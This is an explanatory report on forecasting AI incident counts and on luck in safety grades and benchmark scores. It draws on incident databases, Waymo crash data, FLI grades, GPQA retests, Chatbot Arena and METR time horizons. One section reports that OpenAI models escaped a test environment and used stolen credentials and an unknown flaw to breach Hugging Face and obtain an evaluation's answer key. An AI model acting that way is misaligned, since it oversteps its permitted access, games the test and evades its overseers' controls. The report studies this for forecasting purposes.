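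OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Researchers applied this rate to estimated US users of all major chatbots and got about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's data on how its models handled conversations of this kind, they estimated that about 60% of ChatGPT's responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gave an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7 while the total tripled, so the share that were harmful fell by almost half.

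Over the same two years, the matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, but only six of the 12 were individual cases. Of the other six, three were reports of safety tests and three were general accounts covering many users.

The estimate of harm per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses, so the estimated fall in harm per use is just the fall in that share. If other chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, the estimated fall is too large, and ChatGPT's share of users was shrinking during the period. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in harm and 1.5 in exposure, they put the probability that use grew while harm per use fell at 59%. They gave 10% to an increase in both and 32% to no clear classification. When they tried the method on cyberattacks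 and deepfake scams, they couldn't classify either one.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, attempted a broader comparison for the insurance industry. Their incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database about generative AI, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content, and Anthropic's disclosures, including banned accounts. The usage index combines users of ChatGPT and Gemini, messages, the volume of text that models processed, and companies' spending on access to models, with spending given double weight. From 2023 to 2025 incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by 80% over the period. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 alternative versions that left out one or two of the series.

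In the equation, however, incidents divided by usage equals the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability, so a fall of 80% could come from safer systems or from a smaller share of failures being reported. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of extra media attention on the AI Incident Database, which would make the systems look safer than they are. The companies' disclosures are also biased in the other direction, because they include harm that the companies prevented, and a company that invests more in detection finds more violations.

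Usage figures have problems too, because models that reason at length before answering process far more text per question, which inflates usage without creating proportionally more chances of harm. Trout and colleagues call the exercise descriptive because it has only three yearly data points. They also excluded a one-off mass removal of shared ChatGPT links in 2024, which would have made up over 80% of the actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

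The paper's closest comparison matches one company's incidents with its own use. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation series grew by a factor of 5.1 and daily ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of incidents to messages fell by only about 12%. That 12% is probably a better guide to the size of the uncertainty than the 80% fall, much of which comes from dividing incidents of one kind by use of another kind.

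### A forecast of six to eleven times as many incidents

In 2025 a team of forecasters used the AI Incident Database to predict that yearly incidents would rise by a factor of 6 to 11 within five years. They fitted a Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the expected count, to the yearly totals. They let the growth rate change in 2021 and gave recent years more weight. A second model divided each total among seven types of risk. The median forecast was 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, and simulations gave a 90% range of roughly 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030.

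The team tested the method by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024 from earlier data only. It forecast 91, 120 and 204 incidents, and the totals in the team's version of the database were 98, 149 and 215. The average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple rule that scaled up the average of the last three years. But the simple rule was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the method's lower average error came entirely from 2024.

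The headline multiple depends partly on the starting point. The factors of 6 and 11 compare the 2030 forecast with the 2024 total of 215. The range is about 4 to 8 from the model's own forecast for 2025, and about 3.5 to 7 from Stanford's figure of 362.

The model also can't forecast a fall, whether from a quiet year, a change in editing or a successful safety rule, because the team adjusted its output so that the total never decreases.

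The range for 2030 looks too narrow as well. Starting from 302, it implies average growth of 33% to 53% a year for five years. The team chose the width of its ranges to cover the three test years, so those years can't also show that the ranges are reliable. The one-year-ahead ranges had an average relative width of about 1.7. If that width is relative to the forecast, as is usual, the 2030 range is less than half as wide in relative terms, although forecasts should become less certain further ahead.

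Finally, the model extrapolates the total count and assumes that the intensity of reporting stays stable. McGregor (2026) points out in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that people review the database's entries. At 1,902 entries a year, they would have to review more than five every day. Whether the database reaches that number depends partly on its staff and funding. In the same talk, McGregor called even nowcasting "super hard".

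The forecast was too low for 2025, when Stanford's count was 60 above the median. It's too early to judge the forecast for 2026. The 467 entries added from February to mid-November already exceed the 438 forecast, but many describe incidents from earlier years. If the May–July mix is typical, only about 280 of them concern events in 2026, though several weeks remain and many reports will arrive late.

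A better forecast would give separate ranges for the three factors and multiply them. Suppose a forecaster expects exposure to grow by a factor of 1.5 to 3, the harm rate to change by a factor of 0.6 to 1, and reporting by a factor of 0.9 to 1.3 (all hypothetical). Multiplying the low ends gives 0.8 and multiplying the high ends gives 3.9, though all three factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. This range is uncomfortably wide for a single year, but it allows for a lower count, and the separate ranges show which factor is worth researching further.

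### How reporting laws could break the series

Most countries don't require companies to report AI incidents. The main exceptions are the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that AI incident reporting was not yet widely adopted.

The EU's AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, such as deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

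California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

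These laws may have little direct effect on public totals at first. Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of them requires the authorities to publish the reports, and most entries in the AI Incident Database concern problems such as scams, fake images and invented legal citations, which seldom meet the legal thresholds. The totals could still jump if officials released summaries, or if lawsuits or journalists revealed the reports. The driverless-car data give an idea of the possible size of such a jump. California's mandatory records contained up to 22 collisions a month, while the press-based database never had more than four.

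Reporting laws could also reduce the count. A company that has reported an event confidentially may feel less need to explain it in public, and its lawyers may become more careful about what staff write down. H.R. 9333, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wide range of incident terms and create a path to a broader, national reporting system.

Any of these changes could permanently alter the probability that an incident is reported, shifting the count to a new level with no change in harm. Forecasters know a law's start date in advance, so they don't have to search the data for a break. They can also continue the old series by recording how editors learned of each event. Suppose editors record 700 events in the first year of a new reporting duty, and 150 of them came to light only because of it. Forecasters should then use 550 to compare that year with earlier ones,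 and start the next year's forecast from 700.

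## How much of one developer's bad or quiet year carries into the next?

After allowing for changes in use and reporting, a forecaster who follows a single developer still has to judge how much of last year's incident count, whether twelve or one, was due to the developer's systems and how much was due to luck.

The gamma-Poisson estimate for release counts works here too, with exposure in place of time:

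estimated rate = (a + incidents) / (b + exposure).

Exposure can be measured in any fixed unit, such as a billion conversations or a million miles. a / b is still the average rate of comparable developers, and b is the amount of exposure at which a developer's own record and the group average should get equal weight.

Take a hypothetical group with a = 3 and b = 0.5, so the average is 6 incidents per unit of use. A developer with 12 incidents in one unit gets an estimate of 15 / 1.5 = 10. A developer with 1 incident in one unit gets 4 / 1.5, or 2.7. Both keep two-thirds of their distance from the average. The share changes with exposure, even when the observed rate is the same (all numbers hypothetical):

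| Units of use | Incidents | Observed rate | Share of the surprise kept | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 12 | 33% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 67% | 10.0 |
| 4 | 48 | 12 | 89% | 11.3 |

The forecast for next year's count is the estimated rate multiplied by next year's expected use. For the developer with 12 incidents, the forecaster has lowered the estimated rate from 12 to 10. If use doubles, the forecast is 20 incidents, with a typical error of about 7, so the forecaster should still expect more incidents than this year.

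These weights assume that incidents happen independently. If each failure at a developer produced three database entries, the noise would be three times as large, the share kept would fall from 67% to 40%, and the estimate would be 8.4. The formula also can't correct for the reporting filters, so if journalists watch one company more closely than its rivals, its estimated rate will be too high every year.

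### Evidence from factories, roads and airlines

Researchers in fields with much longer histories than AI have tested how far a bad record predicts the next one. In the classic factory study, published in 1920, Major Greenwood and Udny Yule counted accidents over five weeks among 647 women who made high-explosive shells in wartime Britain. If every woman had faced the same risk, about 406 would have been expected to have no accidents and about 8 to have three or more. The actual numbers were 447 and 26.

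The average was 0.465 accidents per woman and the variance was 0.69. Under the Poisson model, luck alone would produce a variance equal to the average, so about a third of the variation came from real differences between the women. The formula then predicts 0.31 accidents in the next five weeks for a woman who had none, and 1.9 for a woman who had five.

One period's counts can't prove that the women differed in risk from the start. The same pattern would appear if everyone began with equal risk and each accident made another more likely, for instance by shaking the worker's nerve. Which explanation is right matters less to a forecaster, since a bad record predicts further accidents either way, but it matters a great deal to a manager deciding whether to move someone to another job.

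Road engineers have better data, because a junction stays where it is and its record covers many years. Ezra Hauer, who developed the empirical Bayes method for road safety, used counts from 1,142 San Francisco intersections in two successive years of the 1970s. Most of them fall into these groups:

| Accidents in the first year | Intersections | Average accidents in the second year |
|---|---|---|
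| 0 | 553 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 296 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 144 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 65 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 31 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 21 | 3.24 |

The intersections averaged about 1.1 accidents a year. Those with five accidents in the first year were 3.9 above the average that year and about 2.1 above it in the second. Those with none went from 1.1 below the average to a little under 0.6 below. Roughly half of each gap carried over and the rest disappeared, although nobody had done anything in particular to most of the intersections.

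Hauer's full method predicts each site's accidents from its road type and traffic volume, then combines that prediction with the site's own count, rather than shrinking each site towards the average of all sites. Skaug (2026), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Generalization of Empirical Bayes for Crash Rate Estimation*, calls the procedure the workhorse of highway safety analysis, but explains that it runs into problems when traffic volumes are missing for most road segments. Skaug's alternative, fitted to data from Ohio, estimates the whole model jointly instead of fixing parts of it in advance. AI forecasters have the same problem with missing exposure data.

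The road method also allows accidents to grow more slowly than traffic. Dividing by exposure assumes that the two grow in proportion, which may be wrong for AI incidents and usage too. A chatbot's newer users may ask for different things than its early users did, and a developer with a hundred times as many users can afford more monitoring.

Airlines are a closer match to AI developers because they have few accidents and a strong commercial interest in avoiding them. In 2014 Nate Silver compared 56 airlines' records from 1985 to 1999 with their records from 2000 to 2014, adjusting for the number of seat-kilometres flown. Airlines with many safety incidents in the first period tended to have more in the second, but past deaths were almost useless for predicting later deaths. Fatal crashes are rare, and the number killed depends heavily on how full the plane was. Some of the persistence in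 incidents probably comes from countries' regulators and airports rather than from the airlines themselves.

Other information, such as profitability, can help where accident records are sparse. Nancy Rose studied 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) and found that less profitable airlines had higher accident and incident rates, particularly among the smaller carriers.

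### Fixes announced after a bad year

Companies usually announce safety improvements after something has gone wrong, and so do road authorities. Britain's national speed-camera programme normally required a site to have had at least four fatal or serious collisions per kilometre in the previous three years before it could get a fixed camera. Collisions at those sites would therefore have fallen even without cameras, because of regression to the mean.

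The programme's four-year evaluation in 2005 estimated the size of that effect for 216 urban sites, where fatal and serious collisions fell by about 55%. Roughly 35 percentage points of the fall were regression to the mean and 9 were the general downward trend on British roads, which left about 10 that could be attributed to the cameras. The cameras probably reduced these collisions, but a simple before-and-after comparison overstated their effect about fivefold.

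Suppose the hypothetical developer with 12 incidents announces a new safety system and use stays flat. Even if the system does nothing, the forecast for next year is 10 incidents, with a 20% chance of 6 or fewer. If the count is 6, the company can truthfully say that incidents have halved. But a count of exactly 6 is only about 1.7 times as likely if the system really halved the rate (12.6%) as if it did nothing (7.5%). Someone who began with even odds that the system worked should now be about 63% confident.

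A forecaster can judge the fix by looking at the kind of incident it was meant to prevent. If 5 of the 12 incidents involved the same fault and the developer removed it, the forecaster can check whether that fault recurs, using the other 7 as a rough comparison. The forecaster should choose the category before seeing the new counts.

### Waymo's miles and the chatbots' missing denominator

Among AI developers, this arithmetic works best for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo publishes its driverless miles for each city, a list of crashes that researchers can match with reports to the US road-safety regulator, and a comparison with human drivers in the same areas. The regulator requires reports of even minor crashes. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with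 3.77 for human drivers after a correction for unreported crashes.

An earlier version of the same page allows a test. Through December 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles, and its published percentages imply about 122 injury crashes. By June 2026 they imply about 183. Waymo took years to accumulate the first 122 and six months to add another 61, which would look alarming to anyone who didn't know how many miles it had driven.

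With the mileage, the half-year was slightly better than expected. A forecaster in December who knew that about 100 million more miles were coming would have multiplied them by the old rate of 0.71 and forecast 72 crashes, with a typical error of 11. The 61 that happened were one typical error below the forecast, so the fall to about 0.6 per million could easily be chance. (A few of the added miles, in Atlanta, predate January because the earlier page left that city out.)

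Even a good measure of exposure hides differences in risk. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets where its cars operate, and 1.95 on those in Phoenix. If Waymo shifted miles from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall rate could rise even if its cars drove no differently. Waymo adjusts the human comparison for where its cars drive, and a forecaster should adjust the forecast in the same way.

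Chatbot developers publish only occasional figures for users or messages, and no case list that outsiders can match to those figures. Suppose a chatbot developer in the hypothetical group had 12 incidents, but its use was somewhere between half a unit and two units. Its estimated rate would be 15 incidents per unit of use at the low end and 6 at the high end, so its rate could be two and a half times the group average or equal to it.

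A developer's own incident count is easier to forecast than its safety rank among rivals. If use stays level, the two assumptions give forecasts of 7.5 and 12 incidents for next year, which are closer together than the two incident rates. Forecasting the count requires only a rough estimate of the level of use, but a good estimate of its growth. Ranking developers by safety requires the level of use for every developer, in the same unit.

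### Severe events that have happened once or never

If severe events occur at random at a rate of λ per unit of use, the chance of seeing none in n units is e^(−λn), which drops to 5% when λn is about 3. A clean record over n units is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 3/n. On that evidence alone, a developer with no disasters in three years could have a true rate of one a year.

Waymo's city figures show how much the length of the record matters. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so their true rate there is probably below 0.045 per million miles. The human rate there is 0.15, so this is strong evidence that the cars are safer. They had no such crashes in Atlanta either, but they drove only 8.6 million miles there. That record is compatible with a rate of up to 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, and average human drivers would have had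 a 15% chance of no such crashes over the same distance.

Both versions of Waymo's page imply three serious-injury crashes in total across all cities, so the count didn't rise in the 100 million miles between them. At the earlier rate, the forecast was 1.8 more crashes, with a 17% chance of none. The total might still grow, because Waymo marks cases as unknown until it obtains the police report.

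#### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure how well they could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Instead of solving the tasks, the models tried to get the answer key, which was on Hugging Face's systems. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, and took more than 17,000 actions. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the episode "very weird and unprecedented".

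A severe event adds only one to a yearly total. For the hypothetical developer, going from 12 incidents to 13 raises the estimated rate from 10 to 10.7. A separate forecast for severe events changes much more. Suppose that before the year began, a forecaster's evidence from similar developers was equivalent to half a severe event in five developer-years (a = 0.5, b = 5, both hypothetical). The chance of at least one severe event in the coming year was then about 9%. A year without one would lower the chance for the following year to 7%, while one event would raise it to 21%.

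The forecast depends heavily on a and b, and past years are of little use in setting them. Earlier models couldn't find and exploit unknown flaws on their own, so their years without incidents included almost no exposure to this kind of event. The relevant n is the number of tests with weakened safeguards on models capable of such an attack, which was small before 2026. Other developers run similar tests on similar models, so their forecasts should rise too, though by less.

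The answer also depends on how "severe" is defined. An event that seems unprecedented can always be given its own category, such as models that steal answer keys, but the record for that category is then one event over a very short period. A broader category, such as serious security breaches at AI developers, includes more events and more years. It is best to choose the category before the event happens, which in practice means borrowing one from an existing law or incident scale.

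*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives a reason to forecast severity separately from counts. It models expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. A developer that gives its models more freedom to act can raise the probability that a failure leads to harm, even if the number of failures stays the same.

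One disaster can easily mislead a forecaster. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. In their paper's main example, Srivastava and Sah divide that loss by the product of a 0.9 chance of harm and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and infer a 98% chance of failure per software deployment. This treats the loss from one very bad day as the average loss per deployment. A forecaster who also counted the firm's uneventful software updates would get a much lower probability.

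After the breach, OpenAI said it was tightening its infrastructure controls, even if that slowed research, and planned better monitoring of internal tests. In the hypothetical case, a year without another severe event has a 79% chance even if those measures achieve nothing, so a quiet 2027 would be weak evidence that they work. Evidence would accumulate faster from failures that come before harm, such as how often models attempt to leave a test environment and how often monitors catch them. METR's brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the incident is also more useful for judging the fix than another year's incident count.

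### Do safety grades persist?

Some forecasters might prefer expert grades to incident counts, since grades don't depend on rare events. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, has graded AI companies since December 2024. An expert panel reads evidence on each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the overall score is the average of the six. Anthropic came top in the first round of grades with a C, according to United Nations University, and has come top in every round since.

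The table shows overall scores from the three later editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026), on a scale where C is 2.0 and B is 3.0.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
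| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

For the eight companies in both of the last two editions, the scores correlate at 0.96, almost entirely because of the gap between the top three and the other five. Among those five, the correlation is about 0.1. Forecasting that each of them would repeat its December score would have given a total squared error of 0.69, the same as forecasting the December group average for all five. Their December scores were within 0.2 points of each other, so small disagreements among graders could reorder them.

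Letter grades exaggerate changes in a developer's score. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026, which the published scorecard marks with a downward arrow, but its score changed by only 0.03. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported a real change in the ranking, and OpenAI has stayed ahead of Google DeepMind in the two editions since.

Changes in method probably explain part of the largest rises. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute replaced two one-off robustness tests and added three indicators on voluntary commitments. It also gave graders a briefing on Chinese regulation, because the earlier edition had judged Chinese companies by norms of self-governance that matter less in China. Two new experts joined the panel, one based in Beijing. DeepSeek's score then rose by 0.65 and Zhipu's by 0.50, more than any other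 company's.

The July 2026 edition kept the briefing, yet DeepSeek lost most of its gain, so the briefing can't explain the drop. The edition also kept all 35 indicators and added two under current harms, on safety incidents and military use, but Z.ai and Alibaba improved in that area while their overall scores fell. Their biggest falls were in risk assessment, from D+ and D respectively to F, where the list of indicators hadn't changed. Either the companies' practices got worse, or the graders became stricter about the same sort of evidence. Two of the eight panel members had left and one had joined. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't estimate how much two experts would differ over the same company, which forecasters need to know to estimate the noise in the scores.

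A company's score also depends on how much it discloses. xAI didn't return the institute's survey in 2026, for the first time since the index began, and its score fell by 0.52. Meta returned it after skipping the previous one, and its score rose by 0.22. The survey can't explain all of either change, since Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework. But the institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

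The July 2026 grades use evidence up to 3 June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had the best risk-assessment score in that edition, partly for the breadth of its testing. If graders weighted every indicator equally, safety incidents would make up 1/54 of the overall score, and a drop from A to F on that indicator would lower OpenAI's score by only 0.07 points. A forecaster should therefore expect a next score near 2.28, but with a range that extends further below it than above, because graders are free to give the indicator more weight.

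## How much of a record benchmark score is luck?

Noise is easier to estimate in a benchmark score than in a safety grade, because the number of questions roughly determines how large the noise is, and other people can often run the same test on the same model.

People tend to confuse whether a model with a record score would score lower if retested with whether the developer's next model will score lower. In a retest the model stays the same, so any drop must come from luck or from a change in the test. The next model has had different training, usually with more computing power, and can easily beat a lucky score. A forecaster who sees a record broken a few months later therefore learns very little about how lucky the record was.

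### A test with 198 questions

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions with four possible answers each. If a model has an 85% chance of getting a typical question right, the standard error of its score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) = 0.025,

or about 2.5 percentage points. The score will be off by more than that about one time in three. Two equally able models that took separate sets of 198 questions would typically differ by 3.6 points, so beating the old record by two points is weak evidence of a better model.

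Some of this error comes from the choice of questions and some from how the model answers on a particular run. Suppose a model always gets 75% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gets the other 20% right half the time. Its average is 85%. If it answers the same 198 questions again, only its answers to the uncertain 20% can change, and its score is typically 1.6 points from its average on those questions. The choice of questions adds a further 2.0 points of error. (The squares of the errors add, and 1.6² + 2.0² is about 2.5².) Averaging 16 runs would cut the 1.6 to 0.4 but leave the 2.0 unchanged, so a model can get almost the same score in every retest, and part of that score can still be luck.

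Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond while varying the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch AI could not distinguish those differences from chance. Scores varied about as much between runs with the same set-up.

### Developers' own scores against retests

Developers choose which results to publish, so their scores might be systematically too high. To check, Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with the result of its own runs.

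| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's retest (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error of retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
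| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Six of the eight published scores are higher than the retest, but none of the gaps is statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare, at least on this benchmark.

The comparison could easily miss a small overstatement, though. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so its figure comes from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. The other seven published scores are 1.1 points above the retests on average, and six of the seven are higher, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The standard errors in the table are about the size that sampling 198 questions would produce, but developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so sampling can't explain a gap between their scores. The true noise in the gaps is therefore probably smaller than the test assumed. A reasonable guess is that a published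 GPQA score drops by about a point when somebody else runs the benchmark.

Larger gaps usually have a cause other than luck. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The company hosting a model can also affect its score. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and these faults affected a newly released model more than an established one. An early retest of a new open model may therefore come out too low, which a forecaster could mistake for evidence that the first score was lucky.

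### The best of many tries

A fair test can give a biased result if someone runs it many times and publishes only the best score. If 27 variants of a model are equally good and their errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will average 2.0 standard errors above the true level. In the hypothetical GPQA case, a developer who ran one model 27 times and published the best run would report a score about 3 points too high. A single new run would, on average, score at the model's true level.

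The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test many variants in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. Most of them worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

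The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. If the published ranges of about 21 points either way are 95% intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of 17. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so some of the difference was probably real.

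Chatbot Arena's operators replied in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the selection bias is tiny in practice. Each model on the site has at least 3,000 battles, and the bias shrinks as votes accumulate and grows very slowly with the number of variants. In their simulation, based on real Arena data, the effect of 50 identical submissions was an order of magnitude smaller than the 100 points they were disputing.

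A rough calculation gives the chance error in an Arena score. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so near an even contest each point is worth about 0.14 percentage points of win rate. After 3,000 battles, the win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 Arena points. After 1,000 battles, the standard error is about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | Arena points, 1,000 battles each | Arena points, 3,000 battles each |
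|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 14 |

Even a 13-point excess could move a model a few places up a crowded leaderboard, but the excess shrinks as the model collects more votes after release. If the developer chose the winning variant after 3,000 battles and it then collected 9,000 more, the lucky early votes would be a quarter of the total and the excess would fall to about 3 points.

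The simulation by Singh and colleagues gives much larger gains, but the paper's own figures differ. In one passage 10 variants add about 100 points, and in another 20 variants add about 50. For 20 variants to add 50 points, their scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points, over four times the voting error after 3,000 battles. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences between variants, or from far fewer battles. The operators objected to this mixing of luck with real differences, arguing that if one variant really is better, helping the developer find it is part of a benchmark's job.

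The operators are right about retests, because a truly better variant will do well again. A forecaster should therefore subtract only the part of the score due to voting noise. But this assumes that the public gets the variant people voted for, and Singh and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee this. If the developer releases a different version, the score can fall sharply without any bad luck. The developer may also have picked a variant that is better only at pleasing Arena voters.

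### Why METR's longest time horizons are so uncertain

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, so its error is at most a few points. METR's time horizons can be off by a factor of two or more. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimate of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. METR declined to give a more precise figure because only five of its 228 tasks were rated at 16 hours or longer.

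The two intervals overlap almost completely. Because both models attempted the same tasks, they share some of the error, and the comparison is a little more precise than the intervals suggest. Even so, Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the measure, wrote in a note for METR that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The error is so large because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of 80% on tasks of about 70 minutes and 50% on tasks of 12 hours. It gives about 60% at 6 hours and 40% at 24 hours, so misjudging the success rate by ten points changes the time horizon by a factor of two. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model succeeds on about half of them, the standard error of its success rate is 9 points, which is nearly enough to double or halve the time horizon. Shorter tasks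 help determine the curve but provide little information about where it crosses 50%.

METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Adding long tasks does reduce the uncertainty. When METR increased their number from 14 to 31 in January 2026, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could spare a month. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added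 tasks far longer than those in the old set.

#### From 14.5 hours to 12

METR first published an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours, according to AIgazine. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the estimate to just under 12 hours and the upper limit to 66 hours without any new tests of the model.

The mistake was a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. When a strong model has few long tasks it could fail, a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the penalty lengthened the model's time horizon. METR (2026) estimates that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

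A few failures on trivial tasks raised Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon, because they flattened its whole curve and pushed out the point where it crossed 50%. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. When METR gave all models a curve of the same steepness, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was a little over 8 hours. That version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the published method did.

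The task lengths have errors too. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of a task's typical time, and 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are probably shorter than their ratings, just as a leaderboard's top score is probably too high, and this makes the strongest models' time horizons too long. METR's attempt to remove this noise gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, though the method is rough and METR can't rule out that the noise made no difference.

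Other corrections push the figure up. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that time horizons rise by 28% to 47% if failed human attempts count as evidence that a task is long. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by a further 14%. The revision to 12 hours removed one known error, but the true value is still uncertain.

Multiplying a time horizon by a given amount takes a larger gain in ability at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A model with a time horizon in that range can therefore multiply it several times over with a small improvement or a little luck, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes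 a much larger improvement.

### High scores that are not luck

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability even if retests reproduce it. The clearest case is contamination, when the test questions or their answers end up in the training data. Suppose a model would get 80% of GPQA Diamond right, but has memorised the answers to 20 of the 198 questions. Its expected score is 82%, and rerunning the test doesn't change that. The extra two points disappear only on new questions.

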